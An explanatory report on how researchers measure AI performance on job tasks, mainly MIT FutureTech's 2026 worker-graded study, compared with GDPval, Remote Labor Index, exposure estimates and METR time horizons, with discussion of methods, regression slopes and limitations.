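# MIT FutureTech's 2026 worker evaluations and other measures of how well AI performs job tasks

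## Four ways to measure AI on job tasks

Economists and AI companies have been trying to measure how much of the work in ordinary occupations AI can do. Most of this research concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer written requests. Most of it also looks at single tasks, such as drafting a letter or totalling a bill, instead of whole jobs. Researchers use four main methods: having people grade what a model produces for one task, having people grade entire projects, estimating from a written description whether AI could speed a task up, and counting the tasks people already use AI products for.

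Three studies of models released by late 2025 produced results that can seem contradictory. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), from MIT FutureTech, had experienced workers grade AI responses to text tasks from their own occupations. The workers thought a manager would accept 60% of the responses without edits. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models with professionals, and the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gave whole freelance projects to AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

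These results can all be true because the graders used different standards. In the MIT study, a response passed if it was minimally sufficient, and the 60% is an average across 41 models, some of them small or old. OpenAI's graders compared the model's work with a professional's finished work, which is a harder standard, and the 47.6% is the best model's result. On the freelance projects, an agent had to deliver complete files, for example in architecture or game development, that a reasonable client would accept in place of the professional's. Task length explains less of the gap between the MIT and OpenAI figures than one might expect. The average task would take a person about 10.6 hours in the MIT study and 7 hours in OpenAI's, although a few very long assignments raise the MIT average and half of its tasks take under three hours. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so none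 of these figures describes AI today, but the differences in method remain.

### Occupations as lists of tasks

Most of this research starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. The current release covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). O\*NET also groups occupations into broad job families, such as Legal or Management. Much of the information comes from surveys of people who do the work. The task list separates core tasks from supplemental ones. Core tasks have a relevance score of at least 67% and an average importance rating of at least 3 out of 5, according to the list's documentation, *Task Statements*. Freelance work fits this scheme less well, and Mazeika and colleagues used the categories of the freelance platform Upwork instead.

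O\*NET lists 27 tasks for waiters and waitresses, including taking orders, carrying food, clearing tables, checking the identification of people who order alcohol, rolling silverware and recommending wines. Another task, to "prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", is mostly arithmetic and writing, so a system that only produces text could do it. Many of the others require someone to be physically present. By contrast, more than half of the twelve tasks listed for paralegals and legal assistants involve preparing, filing, organizing or researching documents.

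A statement like "prepare checks" is too general for a model to act on, so the MIT team used task instances, which are concrete assignments that represent the general task. In one instance, a restaurant's payment system has gone down, and the waiter must write three separate checks by hand for a table of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%, appetizers are half price before 6 p.m., and the manager has made the nachos free. One model charged $6 on each of two checks for half of a $12 plate of calamari, but with the discount each half should have been $3. The worker who graded the response noted that it contained factual errors.

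Research on job tasks predates LLMs. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a worker's capability to perform tasks. The distinction is useful because machines usually take over parts of a job, so asking only whether a machine could replace a worker misses how the job changes. At airports, for example, machines began to hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, and computers helped the agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly.

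Estimates also depend on whether a study assesses whole occupations or the tasks within them. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 how far computers might take over entire occupations, and studies in that style put a substantial share of jobs at risk. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper that allowed for the different tasks people do within one occupation, estimated that 9% of jobs were at risk on average across 21 countries, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. Its estimate was lower because occupations that looked easy to automate still contained many tasks that were hard to automate.

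A list of tasks omits how the tasks depend on each other. *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity's review of 28 widely cited publications, makes this objection to research that treats a job as a checklist. The objection applies to the restaurant check, where the prompt gave the model every price and discount. A waiter knows that the nachos are free because he was there when the manager said so.

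### What each percentage counts

The table lists the kinds of evidence. Graded output has two rows, one for tasks and one for projects, because projects are much larger.

| Kind of evidence | Who judges | What they judge | What the percentage is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded output: single tasks | People with experience in the occupation | A model's response to one assignment, alone or beside a professional's work | AI responses (acceptance rate) or comparisons with professionals (win-or-tie rate) |
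| Graded output: whole projects | Trained evaluators and subject experts | The complete files an AI agent delivers, beside a professional's | Projects |
| Exposure estimates | Human annotators or an AI model | A written description of a task, with no AI output to look at | Tasks, or workers who have many such tasks |
| Usage records | Usually an AI model that sorts conversations by task | What people asked an AI product to do | Conversations or requests, or tasks that appear often enough |

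The last column causes most of the confusion. The MIT team's acceptance rate is a share of responses, all of them for tasks where GPT-4 estimated that an LLM could save at least 10% of a worker's time. About 63% of the tasks on the O\*NET list met that threshold. Multiplying 60% by 63% would not give a share of all work, because some tasks take much more time than others. A waiter, for example, may spend hours carrying plates and a few minutes on checks.

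A task counts as exposed if raters judge, without testing AI on it, that AI could speed it up by a set amount. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold at cutting the time a task takes by at least half, at the same quality. It concluded that access to an LLM alone would do this for about 15% of tasks, and that additional software built around LLMs would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. From the same kind of ratings, it estimated that around 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% had at least half. The same study can therefore be cited for a figure of 15% or 80%, depending on whether the writer counts tasks or workers and how much future software the writer assumes.

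Mouchel and colleagues describe a usage measure from the AI company Anthropic, which matches use of its model Claude to O\*NET tasks. A task needs at least 100 observations to count, and Anthropic also sets its score to zero if its exposure rating is below a threshold. Only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a score above zero. Because the usage score depends partly on exposure ratings, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

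### Capability, use and employment

These percentages are about what AI can do and what people use it for. Neither determines what happens to employment and pay, although people often read the percentages as forecasts about jobs.

Graded output is the most direct evidence of capability because someone has looked at the work. But a model that can do a task in a test may never do it in a workplace. Mertens and colleagues point out that their prompts contained all the information a task required. An employer would have to gather that information and connect it to the model, which cost or regulation may prevent. Cost alone can be decisive. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots in its Japanese car plants but used far fewer in India. The robots could do the same things in both countries, but Indian labor was much cheaper.

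Usage is limited evidence of what AI can do. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) describes what AI can do, what commercial tools offer and what people use as roughly nested layers, each smaller than the one before. But it also notes that asking a chatbot takes so little effort that people do it without much regard to whether it is good at the task. A logged conversation may reflect a casual experiment or a daily habit, and one task may be spread over several conversations. Low use doesn't necessarily mean that AI is bad at a task, either. Lawyers may do little of their work in a general chatbot because they have specialized legal software, which one company's records would not include.

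For these reasons some researchers measure capability and use separately. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) estimated adoption from public chat data, then tested the model Kimi-k2.5 on work from nine occupations that appeared often in those data. The model generally got the overall workflow right but made mistakes in the details, such as which software tool to call. The chat data alone could not have revealed those mistakes. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) also treats capability and usage measures as related but not interchangeable, though it says a ranking that combines them suits forecasts of displacement risk.

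Even when machines take over tasks, the direction of the effect on employment is not obvious. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports an example from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Over the past 40 years, computers could automate routine tasks for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with decision-making and problem-solving that required training, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks kept simpler work, such as counting and weighing stock, and their wages fell while their numbers rose. Predicting this difference requires knowing how much expertise the remaining tasks demand, as well as how many tasks were automated.

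This misreading affects exposure figures most. Of the 28 publications TechEquity reviewed, it counts 13 that find AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, and more than half of those relied on an AI model to decide which tasks AI could perform. TechEquity describes exposure as a judgement that AI could do a task as well as an expert, whereas Eloundou and colleagues judged whether AI could save time on the task. TechEquity's criticism holds under either definition, because an employer whose staff finish a task in half the time might cut staff or might give them more to do. Eloundou and colleagues do not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them, or predict when anyone will adopt it. None of the four kinds of evidence includes hiring or payroll data, so what follows is about capability and use.

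### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Researchers who study how success changes with task length usually work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 60% probability of success gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and log-odds of about 0.405. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50% and negative below that.

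The reason for the detour is that a probability cannot go below 0% or above 100%, while log-odds can take any value, so one can fit a straight line to them without predicting impossible results. Mertens and colleagues fit this one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the probability that a response is acceptable, T is the time a person would need for the task, and α is a constant that sets the overall level. The duration slope, β, is how much the log-odds change when the task becomes ten times longer. Converting log-odds back to probabilities turns the straight line into an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest around 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

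In the July 2026 version of the MIT study, the duration slope is −0.27, meaning that the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when tasks are ten times as long. If AI starts with a 60% success rate, that tenfold increase lowers the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.135 and the success rate to about 53.4%, a drop of 6.6 percentage points. Starting from 95%, the same change in log-odds would lower the success rate by only about 1.5 points, because the probability curve is flatter there. A slope of −1 would reduce the 60% success rate to about 36%.

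## How workers graded AI output in the MIT study

The duration slope of −0.27 and the 60% acceptance rate both come from scores that workers gave to short pieces of AI writing. Mertens and colleagues belong to MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies AI and its economic effects. Its director, Neil Thompson, told Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, that the group has more than 100 people, about half of them computer scientists and half economists. Mertens and colleagues published the first version of the study in April 2026 and a revision with more than three times as many scores on July 21, using the same basic procedure for both.

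### Choosing the tasks and writing the assignments

Release 29.2 of O\*NET contains 18,786 task statements, many of which describe physical work that a language model cannot do. To screen these out, Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They asked it to estimate how much time a worker of average skill would save on each task, at the same quality, with access to a powerful text-only LLM. GPT-4 sorted the savings into five bands. The team dropped the tasks in the lowest band, 10% or less, which left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6% of the list.

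The threshold of a 10% saving is far below the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues required. For the band just above 10%, the MIT researchers gave the example of scientific experimentation, where an LLM might help document the protocol but do little else. The vast majority of the tasks that passed are only partly text-based, so a person would still have to do the rest.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to count technology that it could reasonably expect to reach the market within 12 to 24 months. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the April version that its author drafted with the help of AI models, objects that some tasks are therefore in the study because of a guess about future AI. This is a fair criticism of the 62.6%, which is only GPT-4's estimate. It applies less to the acceptance rate, because workers graded what existing models wrote. If GPT-4 included tasks that only later models could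 do, those tasks would have lowered the acceptance rate.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, then wrote six task instances for each remaining task. Each instance had to describe one coherent situation in about 150 words, suit an experienced worker in difficulty, and use no more technical language than the job normally involves. The researchers told GPT-5 to write scenarios from ordinary working life and avoid anything that resembled an exam.

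GPT-5 also checked the instances. To pass, an instance had to represent a meaningful portion of the O\*NET task, require only text, and include all the information needed to answer it. GPT-5 could rewrite failed instances up to ten times. The team dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid instances, leaving 11,536 tasks and 69,216 instances in the survey pool.

The coverage check is needed because asking for a plan can turn almost any physical task into a writing task. In their instructions to GPT-5, the researchers gave the example of a home health aide who helps clients bathe, eat and dress. A written procedure for helping clients eat would represent at most 10% of that task, while a draft user manual would represent at least 90% of a technical writer's task of producing documentation.

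Some instances in the study are less clear. One represents the task "assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class". A student has missed a seminar, has an essay on a poem due the next day, and needs help with a vague thesis and inconsistent citations. The model must outline how it would use a 30-minute video call to help. Even if a worker accepts this lesson plan, the teacher would still have to hold the call.

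### The models and their answers

The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. Twenty-one are proprietary, and the other 20 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The models range from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 down to Google's Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 1B has about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while frontier models often have hundreds of billions.

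Every model received the same prompt, which included the occupation, the O\*NET task and the instance. The researchers used each model's default settings and did not tune the prompt for individual models. Five models answered each instance, so no worker compared all 41.

The researchers limited answers to 700 words so that graders would not have too much to read. To address the concern that this held the models back, they note that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. But they had also told the models to write less if possible, which may partly explain the short answers. The limit matters most for large assignments. In one, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer, with selection criteria, a curriculum, mentoring, a way to measure results and a plan for risks, all within a budget of $150,000. The researchers estimate that this would take a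 person a week. That person would presumably hand over more than 700 words, so graders were judging a summary of the program.

### Who did the grading

The team began recruiting workers on September 22, 2025 through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to live in the United States, have at least six months of experience in the occupation, and have an approval rating of at least 75% for earlier work on the platform. As of the April version, 21% of the people who tried to take the survey were ineligible because they lacked the experience.

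A participant chose a task from a list for their occupation and read one instance of it. They had to confirm that they understood the instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If they rejected it, the researchers removed it from the pool and showed them another. The participant then read five answers, each from a different model, and scored them. The researchers did not tell participants that AI had written the answers.

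Participants scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it. A score from 1 to 3 meant that someone would have to redo most or all of the work. A score from 4 to 6 meant that the answer was useful but needed edits. Answers that a worker could deliver unchanged scored 7 if they met the minimum requirements, 8 if they were as good as an average worker's, and 9 if they were better than that. The acceptance rate is the share of answers that scored at least 7.

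Participants also estimated how long the task would take a person and said whether they had enough information to judge the answers. The team used only the scores of people who agreed or strongly agreed that they did.

### Examples of good and bad answers

In the restaurant example, a grader had to notice that the bad answer charged $6 instead of $3 for each half of the calamari.

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
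|---|---|---|
| Check A: burger, pasta and half the calamari | $14 + $16 + $3 = $33.00 | $14 + $16 + $6 = $36.00 |
| Check A: 8% tax on food | $2.64 | $2.88 |
| Check A: two cocktails with 10% tax | $24.20 | $24.20 |
| **Check A: total** | **$59.84** | **$63.08** |
| **Check B: total** | **$8.76** | **$8.76** |
| **Check C: total** | **$9.84** | **$13.08** |

The mistake adds $3.24 ($3 plus tax) to each of two checks, so the restaurant would overcharge the table by $6.48. The rest of the bad answer is correct. It taxes food and alcohol at the right rates, leaves the free nachos untaxed, and subtracts a $15 gift card from check B. It even labels the calamari as 50% off. A worker who skimmed the answer could easily have accepted it.

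Other answers failed because they were hard to use. In one instance, the task was to write a weekend roster for a 150-room hotel, with no more than 760 hours of labor, no shift over ten hours and at least 12 hours of rest between shifts. The bad answer gave the number of people on each shift and said the schedule followed the rules. Its shifts add up to 402 hours, which is within the limit, but it didn't state the total. It also didn't name any staff, so a manager could not check whether each person would get enough rest. The worker found the answer confusing and thought it had missed steps. The good answer assigned shifts to staff with invented names and listed the hours for each, which add up to its stated total of 514.

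An answer could also count as good without finishing the assignment. In a third example, an administrator has to design a training session, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz, for 25 staff who are moving to a new login system. The bad answer has headings for the guide and the quiz with nothing under them. The answer that Mertens and colleagues present as good covers the session in much more detail, but it also lacks the guide and the quiz. It tells the administrator to send staff links to them, so somebody still has to write both.

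### Results across all 41 models

The July version contains 60,845 scores for answers to 12,078 instances, which represent 6,648 O\*NET tasks. Workers judged 60% of the answers at least minimally sufficient (a score of 7 or higher), 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher), and 27% better than an average worker's (9). About 10% of answers therefore scored exactly 7, and about 23% scored 8. The 40% that scored below 7 needed edits or were not useful.

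Most of the acceptable answers in the July data scored above the minimum of 7: only about one in six scored a 7, and almost half scored a 9. Either the models were often very good or the graders were often generous, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. By contrast, Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, a *Fortune* article about the April version, reported that AI was mostly just "minimally sufficient" and compared its performance to that of a disenchanted intern.

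Because the 60% is a share of answers, it does not show how many of the tasks AI can do. The acceptance rate would be 60% if workers had accepted three of the five answers to every instance, in which case at least some models could do each task. It would also be 60% if workers had accepted all five answers to 60% of the instances and none of the answers to the rest, in which case no model in the sample could do the other 40%. In *How will AI automation hit*, a summary from MIT's business school, Murray writes that AI can complete 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without edits, which could lead readers to mistake the share of answers for a share of tasks. Murray also quotes Mertens warning readers not to treat the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should automate today.

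The 60% figure is based on 41 models, none released after August 2025. Sixteen came out before 2025, and the team classed 21 of the 41 as small, with no more than 100 billion parameters. The figure includes answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 that an employer would have had little reason to choose in late 2025. The frontier models of that time did better than the average.

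Tripling the sample between April and July hardly changed the average:

| | April 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| O\*NET tasks | More than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Average score out of 9 | 6.88 | 6.92 |
| Acceptance rate (score of at least 7) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of collected data discarded | 34.6% | 43.0% |

The stability suggests that the April figure was not due to chance in a small sample. It is weaker evidence that the figure is accurate, because the July version uses the same kind of instances, graders and scale, and would repeat any bias they introduced. News coverage sometimes overstated the study's sample size. Bove wrote that the researchers had analyzed performance on more than 11,000 tasks, but that was the number participants could choose from.

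By July, workers had graded instances for only about 58% of the tasks in the pool. In April, Mertens and colleagues said the sample leaned toward white-collar jobs and somewhat lower-paid occupations, with a median wage of $29, compared with $33 for the full set they planned to cover. They also warned that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit may also be hard to automate. If so, the acceptance rate for the whole pool would be lower than 60%.

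### No files, tools or human answers

Every instance had to be self-contained, which excluded much of what people do at work. The models could not open a file, use software, look something up in a company's records or ask a question. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they kept only instances that workers considered realistic and representative. That helps, but a realistic situation can still be presented to the model in an unrealistic way.

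Some instances also lacked necessary information, despite GPT-5's checks. In one, the model must prepare a presentation on the status of a software project in its fifth month, including an explanation of why the project-tracking software Jira shows the work as 65% complete while the finance department says 58%. A project manager would look at both sets of records or call someone in finance. The model has only the two numbers, so it can suggest plausible reasons, but neither it nor a grader can find the real one.

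These restrictions bias the acceptance rate in different directions. Giving the model all the facts makes its job easier than the worker's, especially when collecting them is most of the work, but denying it files and software makes the job harder than it would be for an AI agent that can use them.

A more serious gap is that workers never graded answers written by people, so nobody knows what acceptance rate people would have achieved under the same conditions. If experienced waiters, teachers and project managers had written 700-word answers to these prompts and graders had accepted 95% of them, the average model's 60% would look poor, but if graders had accepted 65%, the model would be nearly as good as a professional. The definitions of 8 and 9 refer to an average worker, but graders had to imagine that worker. Mertens and colleagues cite OpenAI's study, which collected work from professionals,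 as the closest comparison to theirs, and say their own contribution is covering far more tasks. That is a reasonable tradeoff, since obtaining professional work for thousands of tasks would be very expensive. They could still have included human answers in a small part of the sample to show how strict the graders were.

### GPT-5 as both author and test-taker

GPT-5 wrote the instances and decided which ones were valid, and four of the 41 models that answered them were versions of GPT-5. Models may do better on tests they wrote themselves. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examined tests, mainly of machine translation, in which a model both generated the material and scored the results. Each model ranked itself first, higher than the other models' combined judgement placed it.

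How much of this applies to the MIT study depends on where the advantage comes from. *Silencer* (2025) separated three possible sources: a model may phrase questions in a style it understands well, choose subjects it is good at, or supply an answer key that matches its own answers. All three had an effect, and the answer key's was the largest. In the MIT study people did the grading, so GPT-5 supplied no answer key. O\*NET also limited its choice of subjects, although GPT-5 still decided which situation represented each task. Its writing style remains a possible source, since the researchers did not have people rephrase the instances or take any other step to remove it.

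Mertens and colleagues do not discuss GPT-5's role in both writing the instances and answering them. This probably has little effect on the overall result. If each model answered about the same number of instances, the GPT-5 versions would account for about 10% of the answers, so even a rise of ten percentage points in their acceptance rate would raise the overall rate by only about one point. Any advantage could matter more in comparisons between old and new models, because the GPT-5 versions are among the newest in the study.

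Using LLM-written assignments could also affect the results for all 41 models. These assignments tend to be orderly and complete, whereas requests at work are often vague, and working out what the other person wants can be part of the task. Removing self-bias would not fix this problem, and the study has no human-written assignments to use in measuring it.

The grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company funded the study. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company makes any of the models in the study. The researchers published their prompts and the list of models, so others can examine or repeat much of the procedure.

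### How reliable the scores are

Graders may miss errors in an answer that reads well, and evidence from another field suggests that this happens often. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review AI ratings of teaching videos after errors were planted in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Reviewing a video rating is quite different from reading a work document, so the 44% figure cannot be applied directly to the MIT study. But the MIT graders faced a similar difficulty, and they faced no consequences for missing a mistake. If one in ten of the answers they accepted contained an error that should have ruled it out, the true acceptance rate would be 54%.

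Mertens and colleagues do not report planting errors in the AI answers to measure how many their graders missed. They acknowledge that judging only the final output may make the scores less precise, but they think this is unlikely to bias the results much. That would be right if graders were as likely to reject a good answer as to accept a bad one. Fluent writing probably makes accepting bad answers more common, because it hides errors and rarely makes a good answer look wrong.

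Missed errors also matter more in some jobs than in others. *Rising Tides* argues that a minimally sufficient legal brief or engineering calculation is not ready to use if somebody has to verify all of it, and that verifying it could take up the time AI saved. A mistake in a restaurant check costs a few dollars, but minimally sufficient work of either kind is scored as a 7.

The same post suggests that many participants guessed they were grading AI, because AI developers use Prolific to collect data. The answers also contained clues. For example, the "good" plan for the training session begins by restating the occupation and the O\*NET task under a title, which a network administrator would have no reason to do. Nobody knows how often participants guessed, or whether guessing made them harsher or more lenient.

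Some participants may also have lied about their experience or paid little attention. The survey included four attention checks, and the team excluded anyone who failed more than one (11.6% of participants in the July version). It also removed people who rushed, contradicted themselves, gave implausible estimates of task length or scored the answers too uniformly. Altogether, the team discarded about 43% of the data and collected replacements. For some occupations, it could verify participants' work histories directly, and it found no meaningful difference between their responses and those of others who had passed its checks.

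Discarding careless work makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but one of the rules could also have removed honest scores. A worker who thought all five answers were excellent, or all five useless, would have given them nearly identical scores, which the researchers could have mistaken for clicking through the survey. Removing these scores could have raised or lowered the acceptance rate, depending on which kind of worker the rule caught more often.

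The order of the answers could also have biased the grades, because participants saw the models' answers in a fixed order until early February 2026. Those early responses made up three quarters of the April data but about a fifth of the July data. The researchers compared responses from the fixed and random orders and found no meaningful change in their results. In their April estimates, the acceptance rate for a task that takes two and a half hours was about 60% with the fixed order and 61% with a random one.

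Mertens and colleagues report no measure of agreement between graders, so it is unknown whether two workers would give the same answer the same score. Their design also made agreement hard to calculate. Each participant scored five answers at a time, so the 60,845 scores amount to about 12,169 sittings, barely more than the 12,078 instances. Nearly every instance therefore had only one grader. Giving a few hundred instances to a second worker would have shown how much the scores depend on the grader.

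Disagreement between individual graders has little effect on the overall acceptance rate, because strict and lenient graders largely cancel out over thousands of sittings. Even if the five scores from a sitting carried no more information than a single score, the standard error would be only about half a percentage point, provided that no small group of people did much of the grading. Adding more graders would not cancel out leniency that most of them share. Individual differences matter much more in small groups of occupations. In the April version, farming, fishing and forestry had 40 scores from eight sittings, so one worker who rejected all five answers instead of accepting them would have lowered the group's acceptance rate by 12.5 percentage points.

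## Task length and the speed of improvement

Workers in the MIT study also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. Mertens and colleagues used those estimates to ask whether AI takes over work abruptly or gradually. In what they call a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, while its performance on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly changes. In a "rising tide", AI improves at short and long tasks at the same time.

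The duration slope, which is how quickly AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, distinguishes the two patterns. If the slope is steep, success falls from near 100% to near zero over a fairly narrow range of task lengths. Better models move that drop toward longer tasks, and success rises sharply on the tasks it passes. If the slope is flat, success declines gradually with task length, and better models raise it by a similar amount almost everywhere. Workers get less warning when the slope is steep, because someone whose tasks lie just past the drop would see AI fail at them until shortly before it succeeded. With a flat slope, workers would see the improvement earlier, although Mertens and colleagues point out that it could still be disruptive if it were fast.

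The MIT team found that AI success declined gradually as tasks got longer, a pattern it describes as a tide. The July slope of −0.27 is so flat that a straight line in ordinary percentages describes the data well. About 63% of responses to one-hour tasks were acceptable, and each tenfold increase in task length lowered that figure by about six percentage points. The team contrasts this with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR's curves are much steeper, and the MIT team describes them as "crashing waves", a term METR does not use.

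### The two regressions

The basic equation for the duration slope treats a model from 2023 and a model from 2025 as the same. With T in minutes and all 41 models included, the constant α is 1.017 and the slope β is −0.269. To measure improvement, Mertens and colleagues kept only the 31,596 scores for frontier models and added the models' release dates:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + δ × R + β × log₁₀(T)

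R is the number of years between January 2023 and a model's release, and δ is the increase in the log-odds of success per year. Because the slope β is the same for every release date, the whole curve shifts up for newer models without tilting. The researchers tested this assumption by letting the slope vary with release date and found no statistically significant change.

They also suggest why success might follow such a curve, though their results do not depend on the explanation. In their explanation, a task is a chain of steps, and a fatal mistake at any step makes the result unacceptable. The number of steps grows in proportion to the task's duration T raised to a power γ. If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many steps, and if γ is 0.3, only about twice as many. A model gets through some number of steps before its first fatal mistake, and σ measures how unpredictable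 that number is. The duration slope is then −γ/σ.

On this reading, a flat slope could mean that the parts of a long task depend little on each other. For example, a weak section on measuring results in a leadership program need not make the curriculum worse. A flat slope could also mean that σ is large, so success depends mostly on things other than length. Mertens and colleagues attribute differences in slope to γ, but their regression estimates only the ratio of γ to σ, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

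If every step in a task had the same independent chance of failing, success rates would fall much faster with task length than either research group found. A model that succeeded at 60% of tasks would succeed at only about 0.6% of tasks with ten times as many steps, because 0.6 to the tenth power is about 0.006.

### A forecast for a 90-minute task

For frontier models, the July version gives α = 0.438, β = −0.308 and δ = 0.411. For a task that would take a person 90 minutes, the base-10 logarithm of the length is 1.954, so length contributes −0.308 × 1.954, or −0.602, to the log-odds. Adding α gives −0.164, before the term for release date is included.

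| Model's release date | Years since January 2023 | Log-odds | Predicted acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 2024-Q2 | 1.37 | −0.164 + 0.563 = 0.399 | 60% |
| Middle of 2025-Q3 | 2.62 | −0.164 + 1.077 = 0.913 | 71% |
| January 2030 | 7.00 | −0.164 + 2.877 = 2.713 | 94% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount each year, but the percentage rises by about 11 points in the first 15 months and only about 22 in the next four and a half years. By the same equation, the 90-minute task would not reach 99% until 2034.

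The pace of improvement can also be measured by how long the failure rate (the share of responses that are not acceptable) takes to halve. In April, Mertens and colleagues estimated this at 2.4 to 3.2 years for tasks between five minutes and 24 hours long. The July coefficients imply about 2.2 to 2.7 years, measured from the end of 2024 as in the April estimate.

In April, MIT FutureTech forecast that AI would complete most text-based tasks at a success rate of 80% to 95% by 2029. Its July forecast was 88% to 97% by 2030. Most of the increase comes from looking a year further ahead. Moving the April range forward by one year at July's rate of improvement gives roughly 86% to 97%. Both forecasts use the minimally sufficient standard and assume that the model receives all the information it needs.

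The researchers call their forecast an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the pace they observed, which they give several reasons to doubt. Developers have already increased the computing power behind frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and physical limits could hold back computer chips. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve in a region with little data, because most of the observed tasks had success rates between 40% and 70%. But an alternative curve, the complementary log-log, gave similar predictions.

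The "upper bound" is a judgement about the future and is not mathematically guaranteed. If progress sped up, for example because AI did more of the research, success rates could exceed the forecast. METR's measurements show that progress on software tasks has accelerated since August 2025, when the last model the MIT team evaluated came out.

### Why the doubling time looks so dramatic

The same coefficients give a doubling time, which is how long models take to become able to handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Each year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, and each tenfold increase in task length subtracts 0.308. At a constant success rate, log₁₀(T) therefore rises by 0.411 / 0.308, or 1.334, a year. Doubling a task's length raises log₁₀(T) by 0.301, so there are 1.334 / 0.301, or about 4.4, doublings a year. That is one every 2.7 months, compared with 3.8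 months in the April estimate.

A doubling every 2.7 months would mean that feasible task length grew more than twentyfold each year. Much of this speed comes from dividing the yearly gain in log-odds by a small slope. If the gain were still 0.411 but the slope were −1.08, the doubling time would be 9.5 months. When the curve is nearly flat, a slight improvement at every length moves the point where the curve crosses 50% a long way.

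That crossing point can be implausibly high. Using the July coefficients, it is about 30 hours for a frontier model from the second quarter of 2024 and about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, for one from the third quarter of 2025. Nobody observed a model doing 35 weeks of work. Only a tenth of the tasks in the study would take a person more than 25 hours, and no answer could exceed 700 words.

The task length at which models succeed half the time is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. In April, Mertens and colleagues put it at about three hours for 2024 models, a tenth of what the July coefficients imply. Yet the predicted success rates for a three-hour task differ by only about eight percentage points, from 50% in the April version to 58% in the July version. Requiring a score of 8 instead of 7 in the April data cut the 2024 figure from three hours to nine minutes. The researchers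 therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, which they estimated in April at 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

### Larger models and newer models

Developers can improve AI by making models larger, or by training a new model of similar size with better methods and data. Mertens and colleagues compared the two by splitting the 41 models at 100 billion parameters and, separately, at the start of 2025. Their July coefficients give these acceptance rates for a short task and for one that would take a 40-hour week:

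| Models | 10-minute task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 63% | 50% |
| Large | 73% | 55% |
| *Advantage of large models* | *10 points* | *6 points* |
| Released before 2025 | 63% | 47% |
| Released in 2025 | 71% | 56% |
| *Advantage of newer models* | *8 points* | *9 points* |

Large models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, while newer models were better by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The pattern held when the researchers included size and release date in one regression, so it did not arise simply because many newer models were also large.

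The researchers suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine steps, which a larger model has not necessarily had. That would fit the results, but the study cannot test it. Developers changed many things between 2023 and 2025, including training data and the use of reasoning before an answer, and comparing models by release date cannot separate the effects of these changes.

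### How METR measures time horizons

METR also relates success to task length, but it uses different tasks and judges the results differently. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster.

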